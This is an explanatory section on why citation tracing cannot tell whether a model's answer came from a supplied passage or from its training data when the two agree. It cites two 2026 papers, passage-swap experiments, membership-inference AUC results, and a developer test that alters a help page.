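### When the document and the model's training agree

Tracing has a harder limit when two possible sources contain the same information. Suppose the shop's help page gives a limit of 100 photos, and the model also learned this figure in training. The reply "the limit is 100" looks the same whether the figure came from the page or from training. Yu, Xing and colleagues named this problem in *The Attribution Blind Spot* (May 2026).

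In the group's second paper with that main title, published in October, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) argue briefly that the text can't show which source governed an answer. Let O = (q, c, y) stand for the question, the passage and the answer, and S for the source that governed the answer. One system might take its answers from the passage while another recalls them from training. If both produce the same records O with the same probabilities, anything calculated from O alone has the same distribution for both, so no such calculation can identify S.

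If a model answers "Paris" both with and without a passage that names Paris, a researcher can learn more by replacing "Paris" with "Rome" in the passage and asking again. A switch to "Rome" shows that the model follows the altered passage. It doesn't show where the original "Paris" came from, because the model may have used its memory until the two sources disagreed.

How often models switch from their own earlier answer to a passage's answer depends on the dataset. On 120 questions from one dataset, Llama 3.1 8B gave the altered passage's answer 75 times, its own earlier answer 37 times and something else 8 times. On another dataset, it followed the passage 94.2% of the time. An average from one set of questions is therefore a poor guide to which source the model used for a particular answer.

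Examining models' internal states hasn't solved the problem either. In the May paper, Yu and colleagues compared nine models' internal states with and without a passage, and used the differences to predict whether the passage had been in the training data. Their predictions had an AUC of 0.71 to 0.95, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Methods based on the probability of the text reached at most 0.60. However, they labeled the passages by date, counting Wikipedia text from before March 2017 as seen in training and text from after February 2018 as unseen. Even a correct prediction would show only that the model could have answered from memory.

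In the October paper, Yu and colleagues tested five small models whose training data is known exactly and found AUCs of 0.505 to 0.510, no better than guessing. The AUC for a larger model, OLMo 2 7B, was 0.508, although that test was too small to rule out a weak signal. The May paper's higher figures may therefore partly reflect differences between older and newer Wikipedia text. This isn't certain, because the two papers also tested different models.

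Two turns can create the same ambiguity. If both the customer and the help page give the limit as 100, deleting one leaves the other, and ContextCite's linear model can underestimate the influence of each.

This does no harm to someone who only wants to know whether the claim has support, because the help page supports it whichever source the model used. The source matters when the page changes. If the shop lowers its limit to 80, an assistant that was relying on memory may keep saying 100 and citing the page. A developer can check for this in advance by changing the figure in a test copy of the page and seeing whether the assistant's answer changes.
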